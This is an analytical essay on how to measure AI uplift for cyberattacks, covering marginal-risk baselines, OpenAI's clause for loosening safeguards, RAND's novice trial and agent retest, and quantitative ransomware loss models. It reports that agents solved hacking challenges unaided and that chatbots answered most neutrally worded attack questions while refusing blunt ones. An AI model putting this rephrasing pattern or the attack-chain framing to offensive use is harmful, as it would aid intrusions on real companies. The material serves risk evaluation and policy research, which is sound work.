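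Fang and colleagues also used the cost of human labour as a baseline. Each run of their agent cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so each success cost about $8.80. They estimated that a human expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25. If those estimates are right, the agent cost a little over a third as much as the expert. But the half hour is an assumption, and an expert who downloads a public exploit might need much less time.

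The critics' point was a strong objection to the claim that the agent gives skilled attackers new abilities. It applies less to beginners, who may not know where to find a public exploit or how to adapt one that fails. It also doesn't rule out an uplift in volume, since an agent could work through a long list of flaws overnight. The experiment had no human participants, so it could not settle either question. A useful test would have given beginners the descriptions and a search engine, then compared those who also had the agent with those who did not.

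The argument that a public exploit already exists has become much weaker since then, because it cannot apply to flaws that nobody had found. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. For those 588, the relevant baselines are skilled people and other models, and OpenAI's count does not show how either would have done in the same time.

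### The argument for comparing

The case for judging models by what they add can be set out in three premises.

1. A safety rule should restrict a product only where the restriction reduces harm.
2. Restricting a product reduces harm only if attackers cannot do nearly as well with something they already have.
3. Nobody can know whether that is so without comparing the product with what attackers already have.

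A safety rule therefore needs to compare a model with the tools attackers already have. Search engines, the usual example, help almost every attacker who uses a computer, so a rule against anything that helps attackers would count them as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* therefore reserves the strictest procedures for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", and gives search engines as its example of such a tool. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 version, has a similar test. It tracks a kind of capability only if the resulting harm is "net new", meaning that the same people could not cause it on the same scale and at the same cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

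The search-engine example refutes rules based on whether a product helps attackers, but not a rule based on whether a product can carry out a whole attack on a company network unaided. No search engine can do that, so a sufficiently demanding threshold of absolute capability would leave search engines alone without any comparison. But a developer could not learn from that threshold whether withholding the model would achieve anything.

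Critics of marginal standards mostly attack the first premise. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory that does dangerous research on viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Few people would accept the equal carelessness of other laboratories as a reason to let it continue. Williams and colleagues make the same point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. In these cases the public expects each participant to meet a standard, whatever the others do.

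Commenters on *marginal risk is bs* then argued about how much smaller marginal risk is than total risk. One reasoned that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total. Another objected with a case of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the disaster. The objection holds, because two such developers give a total risk of 1 − 0.2² = 96% and a third raises it to 99.2%, so each of the three adds only 3.2 points. The problem nearly disappears when the risks are small. Three developers at 1% each give a total of just under 3%, and each adds almost a full point.

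So marginal reasoning divides responsibility badly when everyone is dangerous, though it works fairly well when everyone is fairly safe. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two would have caused the illness. Every company could say that its own mine made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable anyway.

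### The argument from drift

A second objection accepts that safety rules need comparisons and attacks the way the baseline moves.

1. The test compares each new model with the best model attackers already have.
2. The test passes any model that adds less than a set amount, say 10 points.
3. Once released, a model becomes part of the baseline for the next.
4. The harm depends on how much attackers have gained in total, whatever the size of the latest step.

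Under these rules, ten releases that each add 5 percentage points to an attacker's success rate will all pass, although together they add 50. If p₀ is the success rate at the start and pₙ the rate after n releases, the increases from each release add up to pₙ − p₀, but the test applies only to each increase separately. A novice who began at 2% would end at 52%, whereas a single release with the same effect would exceed the limit by 40 points.

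How often developers release models then affects whether the models pass. If one developer reached the same 50 points in four steps of 12.5, every step would fail the test, though the danger would not change. This also happens without any plan if several companies each release a model slightly better than the last.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this worry "risk creep". Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution small and nobody notices the total. They think this is more likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies the same danger in a shift towards post-AI baselines.

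The objection is sound, but it depends on the first and third premises, and the definition of uplift doesn't require the baseline to move. One reply is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI does this for biological weapons, where its High threshold is defined by how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that describes how the company meets its legal duties, keeps the same wording. Against a fixed baseline, the second of the ten releases would reach the 10-point limit.

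A fixed baseline has its own drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also becomes harder to measure each year, since a trial would have to keep participants away from the AI now built into ordinary search engines and office programs, and recruit people who had not already learned from those tools. Once every new model passes the limit, the test can no longer distinguish a model that adds 1 point to what everyone already has from one that adds 30.

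The other reply is cumulative assessment, where evaluators keep a running total of uplift since a fixed date and act when it reaches a limit. This detects the combined effect of the ten small steps and still shows the size of each. It doesn't settle which companies should face restrictions. If five companies each contributed 5 points, the total would reach a limit of 10 at the second release, and the second company would face restrictions that the first escaped for doing the same thing. Someone outside the companies would also have to keep the total.

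It makes sense to publish both figures because they inform different decisions. In the invented example, a developer would report that novices gained 56 points over ordinary tools and 3 points over last year's model. The 56-point gain is a reason for safeguards and better defences, and a developer that left it out would be omitting the result that would worry the public. The 3-point gain is a reason to doubt that withholding this one model would protect many people.

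### When a rival's model is the baseline

Drift can also affect safeguards. The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that once attackers have an equally capable and less protected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm.

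The 2023 framework had no such clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but it permits only weaker safeguards, under the stated conditions. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was milder than the clause and referred only to a rival's "high-risk" system.

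OpenAI was not the only developer to do this. By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models as a baseline, according to Williams and colleagues. In its policy at the time, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

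One motive is probably cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that bears this overhead while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues find the basic reasoning intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and developers struggle to judge even their own. Even if it judged correctly, total misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both.

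For cyber attacks, the first two conditions may well hold for organised criminals, who share tools and have reason to look for the weakest safeguards. They are less likely to hold for a casual user who knows one famous chatbot and would not bother to download and run a model. That user would gain a great deal if OpenAI lowered its safeguards. The third condition is doubtful for anyone, because of the earlier point about combining models.

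The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it does not set a minimum, because the least careful developer still determines how far the others may go. The other main condition, no meaningful increase in overall risk, has no numerical threshold, so a series of adjustments that are each too small to be meaningful would repeat the drift problem.

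The clause probably still stood in late 2026. The May 2026 governance framework does not contain it, but according to that framework, the Preparedness Framework also remains in use. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 version for the definition. In November it applied the same scale to GPT-6 Cyber.

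OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from the clause that year. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company said it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its own safety standards, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases.

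## A randomised trial and an agent retest on the same hacking challenges

RAND published two studies, four weeks apart, that used the same hacking challenges. In the first, people with AI chatbots did little better than people without them. In the second, an AI agent solved every challenge in under an hour. Someone who read only the first study could conclude that AI adds almost nothing for a low-skilled attacker, while someone who read only the second could conclude that it adds almost everything.

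### The trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of them AI tools and put the other half in control groups with no AI.

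The AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged the challenges into three attack chains, each a series of questions that make up a complete attack. It also grouped the participants by skill, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

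RAND generally found no statistically significant uplift in finishing a whole chain at any skill level. (A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20.) Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

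Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than speeding up every step equally.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those, or about 16 people (one in five of the AI group), needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured what people get from models with their safeguards on, whereas AISI switches safeguards off for its cyber ranges. RAND's condition is the right one for a casual user of a released product, but it probably understates what a more persistent user could get.

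### How much 157 people can show

"Not significant" is easy to misread as "no effect", and a rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that half the participants were novices, so that about 39 had AI and 39 did not, and that around 40% of them finished the easiest chain. Both figures are assumptions. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is then

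√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 39) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

An estimated gain of 18 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +40. If AI truly raised novices' completion rate by 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only a little more than a third of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 230 novices for a true gain of 18 points and about 3,000 for a true gain of 5.

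The trial still shows that the 2025 chatbots did not transform what beginners could do in a day. If they had taken novices from 20% to 80% on the easiest chain, RAND would almost certainly have seen it. But the chatbots may well have helped enough to matter to a safety team.

The 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of four groups instead of two. Under the same assumptions, its margin of error is about 31 points. RAND describes the gap only as a possible sign of "skill-levelling", the pattern in some other studies where AI helps the weakest participants most.

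On the harder chains, almost nobody in either group finishes, so the difference in completion rates is close to zero however much AI helped with the earlier steps. Even if AI had taken people from a quarter of the way through to three-quarters, the completion rate would not have changed. RAND's finding about the first questions came from examining individual steps within the chains. It recommends that future work measure the bottleneck tasks, where a modest uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

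The speed figures compare only the people who finished, so randomisation does not ensure that the two groups are comparable. If 10 of 40 novices finish without AI and 17 of 40 finish with it, the extra seven are probably weaker, slower people who would otherwise have given up, and they raise the AI group's average time. A novice who would have finished anyway may therefore save more time than the factor of 2.2 suggests. But with so few finishers, the ratio could be well off in either direction.

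### The retest

RAND then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, on the same challenges, using two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

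| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 28 May 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| Models | Leading models available by August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 |
| Form | Chatbot | Agent |
| Who did the hacking | 157 people, half of them with AI | The agent, with minimal oversight |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
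| Result | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | The agent solved every challenge |

The models cost less than $20 in total for all the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do tasks that both novices and fairly advanced users had failed in 2025. They also point out that public attention was on Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted, while models already on sale could do these tasks.

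### Why both results can be right

RAND estimated marginal uplift in the trial, but its retest measured something close to absolute capability because the agent worked nearly alone. These two quantities can differ even for the same model, and several other things had also changed between the trial and the retest.

The models were newer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long task length takes to double from eight months, in November 2025, to 4.7 months. Over the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026, task length would have doubled at the slower rate and more than tripled at the faster one. AISI calls these measurements inexact predictors of performance, since models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

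The newer models also ran commands themselves. Someone using a chatbot has to read the advice, type the command, copy back the error message and notice when the advice is wrong. If an attack took 200 commands and each exchange with the chatbot took two minutes, the typing and copying alone would use six hours and 40 minutes of the eight available, even if all the advice were correct. An agent avoids nearly all of that delay, and repeated errors don't discourage it.

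Delegation changes the arithmetic of uplift too. When a person works with a chatbot, success depends partly on that person's judgement. When a person hands over the whole task, the success rate is simply the agent's, whoever gave the instruction. If g is the agent's success rate and b is what the person could manage without it, then

U = g − b,

so the people who start lowest gain most. The trial's control groups supply a value for b on the harder chains, which is close to zero. If g is close to 100%, the uplift for a novice who delegates is close to 100 points on those chains, although the uplift for a novice with a 2025 chatbot was close to zero.

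Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an intruder who has already delegated in this way, giving an agent vague instructions and leaving it to do most of the technical work.

Refusals may also account for some of the gap. They slowed many of the trial's participants, but any refusals the agent made did not stop it from reaching the end of every challenge.

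RAND changed both the models and the way of working between the two studies, so we can't tell from them how much each change contributed. To separate the two, an evaluator would need to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots. A doubling or tripling of task length looks too small to explain the change from almost no completions in eight hours to a full set completed in under an hour each, so delegation probably explains much of the difference.

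### What the retest leaves open

The value of g for a real novice is still a guess. In the retest, the instructions came from RAND researchers who had built the study and knew what a solution looked like. They gave minimal help, but a beginner might not recognise a stalled process, or might stop the agent when it was on the right path. RAND accepts that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install and run, but expects that barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps. This is plausible, and a second trial giving novices only Claude Code would test it directly.

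The agent also cannot have made many runs for under $20. If it had solved a challenge in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 29%. This uncertainty hardly matters for an attacker who can retry freely, because even if the agent succeeded only one time in ten, the expected cost of solving the whole set would be at most about $200.

In one of the successes, RAND saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. This is a flaw in the measurement, since the later model's result partly reflects the earlier model's work. RAND is more interested in what it implies for victims. If a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in, the next agent may get in more cheaply than any benchmark would predict, and investigators may find it harder to work out who did what.

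The retest had no defenders either, and RAND thinks that future tests need people who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests cost much more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. RAND adds that AI may also be strengthening defence, which a test of attackers alone does not measure. RAND also claims that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", which goes beyond the data from its challenges. The claim is more convincing for known flaws in neglected systems, which resemble the test conditions, than for monitored networks.

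### How uplift trials can mislead

Randomised trials measure uplift directly, but they have their own weaknesses. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected these in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* by interviewing 16 researchers who had run such trials in fields including cybersecurity, biosecurity and education. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, just before RAND's trial began. The studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. RAND's trial, with 157 participants, was therefore fairly large by the field's standards, but it was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably.

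Researchers cannot recruit the people they are worried about, so they recruit students or professionals instead. A volunteer with a free day and nothing to gain from the attack may give up where a criminal would try again the next day. The choice of tasks is also a compromise. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied, and RAND could study only three chains. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, worried about whether the laboratory tasks resembled the real world: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

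Uplift depends on skill with AI as well as skill at hacking. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, and possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice. A trial of today's novices can therefore understate how much the same model will help next year's novices.

The control group may also cheat. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't obtain the drug, but in an AI trial they may be able to open a chatbot in another window. Suppose a fraction c of them do so and gain as much as the AI group. The control group's success rate rises by cU, and the measured uplift falls to

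U(1 − c).

If the true uplift were 20 points and one in five people in the control group cheated, the measured uplift would be 16 points. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty after the study to participants who admitted breaking the rules, so that analysts could leave out their data.

The model can change during the trial. While still designing the cybersecurity trial, the interviewee noticed that the model had begun to refuse far more often after an update. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the result covers more than one version of the model. The comparison may be less fair if different participants get different versions. RAND's trial ran for several months, long enough for this to be a real concern.

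Participants also know whether they have AI, which can raise or lower their effort. Some of RAND's "onboarding" uplift may come from this. The extra motivation is an error to remove when measuring only the model's technical help, but it is arguably part of the effect when judging attackers, because a real beginner who feels encouraged by a chatbot is also more likely to persist.

Cheating by the control group, refusals, inexperience with AI, a short deadline and a narrow choice of tasks lower the estimate, while unrealistically easy targets raise it. On balance, a low result from an uplift trial is weaker evidence of safety than a high result is of danger, provided the trial was large enough for the high result not to be luck.

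Readers often can't check which of these problems apply. One interviewee complained that developers' reports do not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an intensive project. RAND recommends that regulators require developers to report uplift, but such reports would be of little use without those details.

### Other evidence on people hacking with AI

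Meta reported an earlier trial in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). In it, 62 volunteers from inside the company attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Meta found no significant improvement with the model, but everyone used it second, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison.

Evidence from a large contest suggests the opposite of RAND's about who benefits from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from NeuroGrid, a three-day capture-the-flag competition with 36 challenges run by the company Hack The Box. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times more tasks overall and up to 4.1 times more among the elite, while less skilled teams fared worse with it. Hack The Box attributes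 this to beginners being unable to check the AI's output or direct it well. The best human-only team still solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32.

Nobody assigned those teams at random, and the ones that entered with agents probably differed from the rest in experience, money and enthusiasm. If Hack The Box defined the top 5% within each group, the comparison included six AI teams. The results are therefore weak evidence about uplift and do not refute RAND's hint that novices gain more. But the explanation fits the difference between assistance and delegation. A beginner may get in an agent's way when supervising it through a hard puzzle, but does not need to understand the solution when delegating a task the agent can finish alone.

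Studies of teaching come closer to RAND's "onboarding" effect. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that an agent system made it easier for beginners to start learning to solve hacking puzzles, by giving them a structured way to approach the problem. The study concerned learning, so it is not evidence that those beginners could attack a company. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) uses data from a competition to examine how performance varies with the amount of human involvement, from people who steer the model to agents that act with little intervention. RAND's two studies covered only the ends of that range.

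### Delegation and the age of a trial

A trial that gives people a chatbot and counts how many succeed cannot detect uplift from delegating the task to an agent. Evaluators can address this fairly simply by adding a third group that receives an agent and a one-page guide to running it. If people already use the models as agents, a trial without this group would test a way of working that many attackers have abandoned.

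The age of the models is harder to deal with. By the time RAND published the trial, the newest models in it were about nine months old, and RAND had results from their successors within a month. The same problem affects the 153-person biology laboratory trial that CSIS cites. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with only the internet, which is consistent with four of 77 people and five of 76. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, working with RAND, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Inaccurate advice therefore explains some of the missing uplift in 2025, and a reader could not assume that uplift would still be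 missing a year later.

Repeating a full trial for every new model would be impractical. RAND's participants spent a combined total of up to 1,256 hours on the challenges, while the agent cost under $20. An evaluator can keep the challenges and the control group's results, run each new model on the challenges as an agent, and use human trials only to check whether novices achieve the agent's success rate. The control group's results would also need updating occasionally, as ordinary users learn from AI.

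## Operational risk: how much harm would follow

Operational risk depends on how many novices would attack a real company, how many companies are as poorly protected as the practice systems, and how much each victim would lose. RAND's two studies had no real victims, and their results would not show any of these things even if every novice could now finish every challenge.

### The formula

A risk assessment usually identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will cause harm, and estimates how bad the harm will be. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that tests of hacking ability cover only the first step and some of the second. Choosing a skill to test identifies a hazard. A high score makes it more likely that attackers will use a model for that purpose, but their choice also depends on cost and convenience, and the score doesn't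 measure damage.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the same idea into a multiplication. For one kind of attack,

R = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage from a success. If 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected loss is $4 million a year. Tests of absolute capability bear mainly on P. Uplift can change any of the four, since a better tool may also draw in new attackers, speed up existing ones or bring richer victims within reach.

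Murray and colleagues prefer numbers to adjectives because people can check them. Almost any later figure would fit a prediction that AI will raise losses "significantly", but a prediction of a tenfold rise is wrong if yearly losses barely move. Numbers also make it possible to limit risk itself, as American aviation rules do by requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. However, aviation has decades of accident records to support that figure, while there is still little data on losses traceable to AI.

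### What makes attackers adopt a tool

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at the network company Cisco, list four things that make attackers more likely to adopt an AI tool:

- It cuts the cost of what they already do. For tasks that both people and AI could complete, the pair cite an analysis by METR that put the cost of AI at about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour.
- It lets them attack many more targets at once, which appeals to states as well as criminals.
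- It is easy to use, which matters most to opportunists with little training.
- It gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods.

Three more factors set the damage: who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people join in. (In the formula above, the last of these would raise N instead of D.)

Phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages, shows why a tool can meet these conditions and still change little. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, in bulk and for anyone who asks. Yet phishing had not surged in the figures available to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, which ran to 2024. Writing the email may never have been the hard part, or researchers may have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the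 most gullible people reply. If he is right, more convincing emails would not help those scammers.

Slow adoption would also explain the flat figures, as the pair accept, and in that case the rise would simply come later.

### A hundred questions for three chatbots

Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their framework to one hazard, attackers who ask an ordinary chatbot for technical help. They wrote 100 questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. Each question asked for one small piece of help in neutral language, and each had a second version that stated the malicious purpose openly. They ran everything five times on three leading models of 2024 and compared the results with those for 40 blunt requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark.

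| Model | Answered blunt requests | Answered with purpose stated | Answered neutral questions | Correct on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models answered at least 90% of the neutral questions, and two of the three were right about half the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate, though those figures alone might have suggested it was high. The chatbots somewhat sped up attackers' use of known techniques, but they did not cut costs dramatically, allow attacks on a new scale or improve evasion. Attackers also still needed technical knowledge to use the answers.

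The last point is persuasive, because the value of a source that is right half the time depends on whether the user can tell which half. But the step from the table to "moderate" is a judgement. The pair didn't estimate how many attackers would use a chatbot or what the attacks would cost, so nobody could later show that the verdict was wrong. They also scored many answers by searching for expected words, and called the results preliminary.

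The verdict is now out of date. The pair named developments that would worry them more, including freely downloadable models that scored much higher and tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. They also noted that hacking agents still took great skill to build, and that more people could start using them if this changed. By the time of RAND's retest in 2026, an agent program that anyone could buy could solve challenges that nearly everyone in the trial had failed.

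### Can anyone forecast this?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. An obstacle that makes an attack impractical today may disappear suddenly, and forecasts that rely on it will then be wrong. On this view, researchers should test capabilities broadly as an early warning instead of guessing which ones attackers will adopt.

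The pair agree that their framework is incomplete and has probably missed crucial factors. They reply that researchers cannot build defences against everything and so need some way of choosing, and that the objection disputes their method but not the aim of matching research to real harm. As a warning, they point to "adversarial examples", images altered so that a computer misreads them, which researchers have studied since 2013. The founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, but the pair found no documented case of criminals using the technique, in its mathematical form, to do harm.

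This addresses how to spend researchers' time, but it does much less to protect a forecast from surprise. The rapid arrival of easy-to-use agents was the kind of change the objection describes, and broad capability tests detected it. Those tests would equally have raised an alarm about adversarial examples, so an alarm is a reason to examine the other factors rather than a forecast of harm. A sensible compromise is to list the obstacles that a low risk estimate relies on and redo the estimate when one of them disappears.

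### An attack as a chain of steps

In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, stay undetected for long enough in 25% of those, and turn their access into money in 40% of those. So 2% of attempts (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40) make money, or 20 a year.

A new model then raises the access rate to 60% and changes nothing else, so 6% of attempts, or 60 a year, now bring in money. What happens next depends on things that no test of the model would measure.

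| Situation | Attempts | Access | Undetected | Paid | Payments a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 20 |
| Better access | 1,000 | 60% | 25% | 40% | 60 |
| Better access, launderers handle only 20 payments | 1,000 | 60% | 25% | 13% | 20 |
| Better access, ten times the attempts | 10,000 | 60% | 25% | 40% | 600 |
| The same, but defenders notice more | 10,000 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 240 |

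In the third row, the criminals depend on people who can launder only 20 payments a year, so the tripled access rate earns them nothing extra. The harm to victims depends on how the criminals respond. If they stop once they have their 20 payments, they need only 333 attempts, and the number of undetected intrusions stays at 50 a year. If they keep going, the number rises to 150, and the affected companies have to repair their systems whether or not anyone gets paid.

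The fourth row shows the opposite effect. Ten times as many attempts at three times the success rate produce 30 times as many payments, provided the launderers can handle that many. The fifth row covers the case where so much activity attracts attention.

The probability of success also cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no such limit. A step that succeeds 40% of the time can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most, and one that succeeds 20% of the time by a factor of five, whereas automation can multiply attempts by a hundred. A model that carries out a mediocre attack very cheaply may therefore do more harm than one that perfects a single step.

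Success rates affect the number of attackers too. Suppose an attempt costs $1,500 and a successful one brings in $50,000. At a 2% success rate the average return is $1,000, so the attack loses money and rational criminals won't attempt it. At 6% the average return is $3,000, which gives them a reason to start. Cutting the cost to $900 would also make the attack profitable, even at the 2% success rate. A small change in the model can therefore cause a sudden change in N, which is one reason forecasts miss turning points.

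### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

In December 2025 a team led by the research organisation SaferAI tried to do this with real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a leading state's spies. The scenarios in between involve ransomware, data theft and sabotage of electricity networks.

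The team began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Their most detailed example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The team started with an estimated 700 criminals and groups who work with ransomware suppliers, then narrowed these to groups with the right size, targets and methods. That left about 10 groups (plausible range 1 to 40), each making an estimated 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). The chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one, were as follows.

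| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
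| Locking the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of completing the nine technical steps and a 1.9% chance of also getting paid. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then collect about 38 ransoms a year. The scenario assumes the groups hope for an average ransom of $100,000, which would bring the total to $3.8 million. The model also counts the victims' recovery costs, which this total excludes.

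This calculation is rough, because Murray and colleagues gave each factor a range rather than a single value. Combining the lowest figures for groups and attempts gives 75 attempts a year, and combining the highest gives 20,000. Public records do little to narrow the ranges, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

To connect the baseline to AI, the team used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate the number of groups, or the chance of gaining administrator rights, if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. Nine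 experts did this twice, with a discussion in between.

The work took so much effort that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario for small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results. A computer then repeatedly drew values from all the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

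### What the model found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best models solved about half of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those on BountyBench. The second was "saturated", meaning a model could solve even the hardest tasks.

Expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, and were considerably higher still at saturation. No single factor drove the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would bring more risk of arrest. AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. It helped ransomware groups much more against small firms than against large ones, so there was no clear sign that it let them move to bigger targets.

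At the 2025 level, the largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs, where Lukošiūtė and Swanda had seen little effect. The simulated experts credited AI with personalising emails and researching their recipients, tasks that go beyond writing fluently. The rise is their estimate, not an observed increase in attacks.

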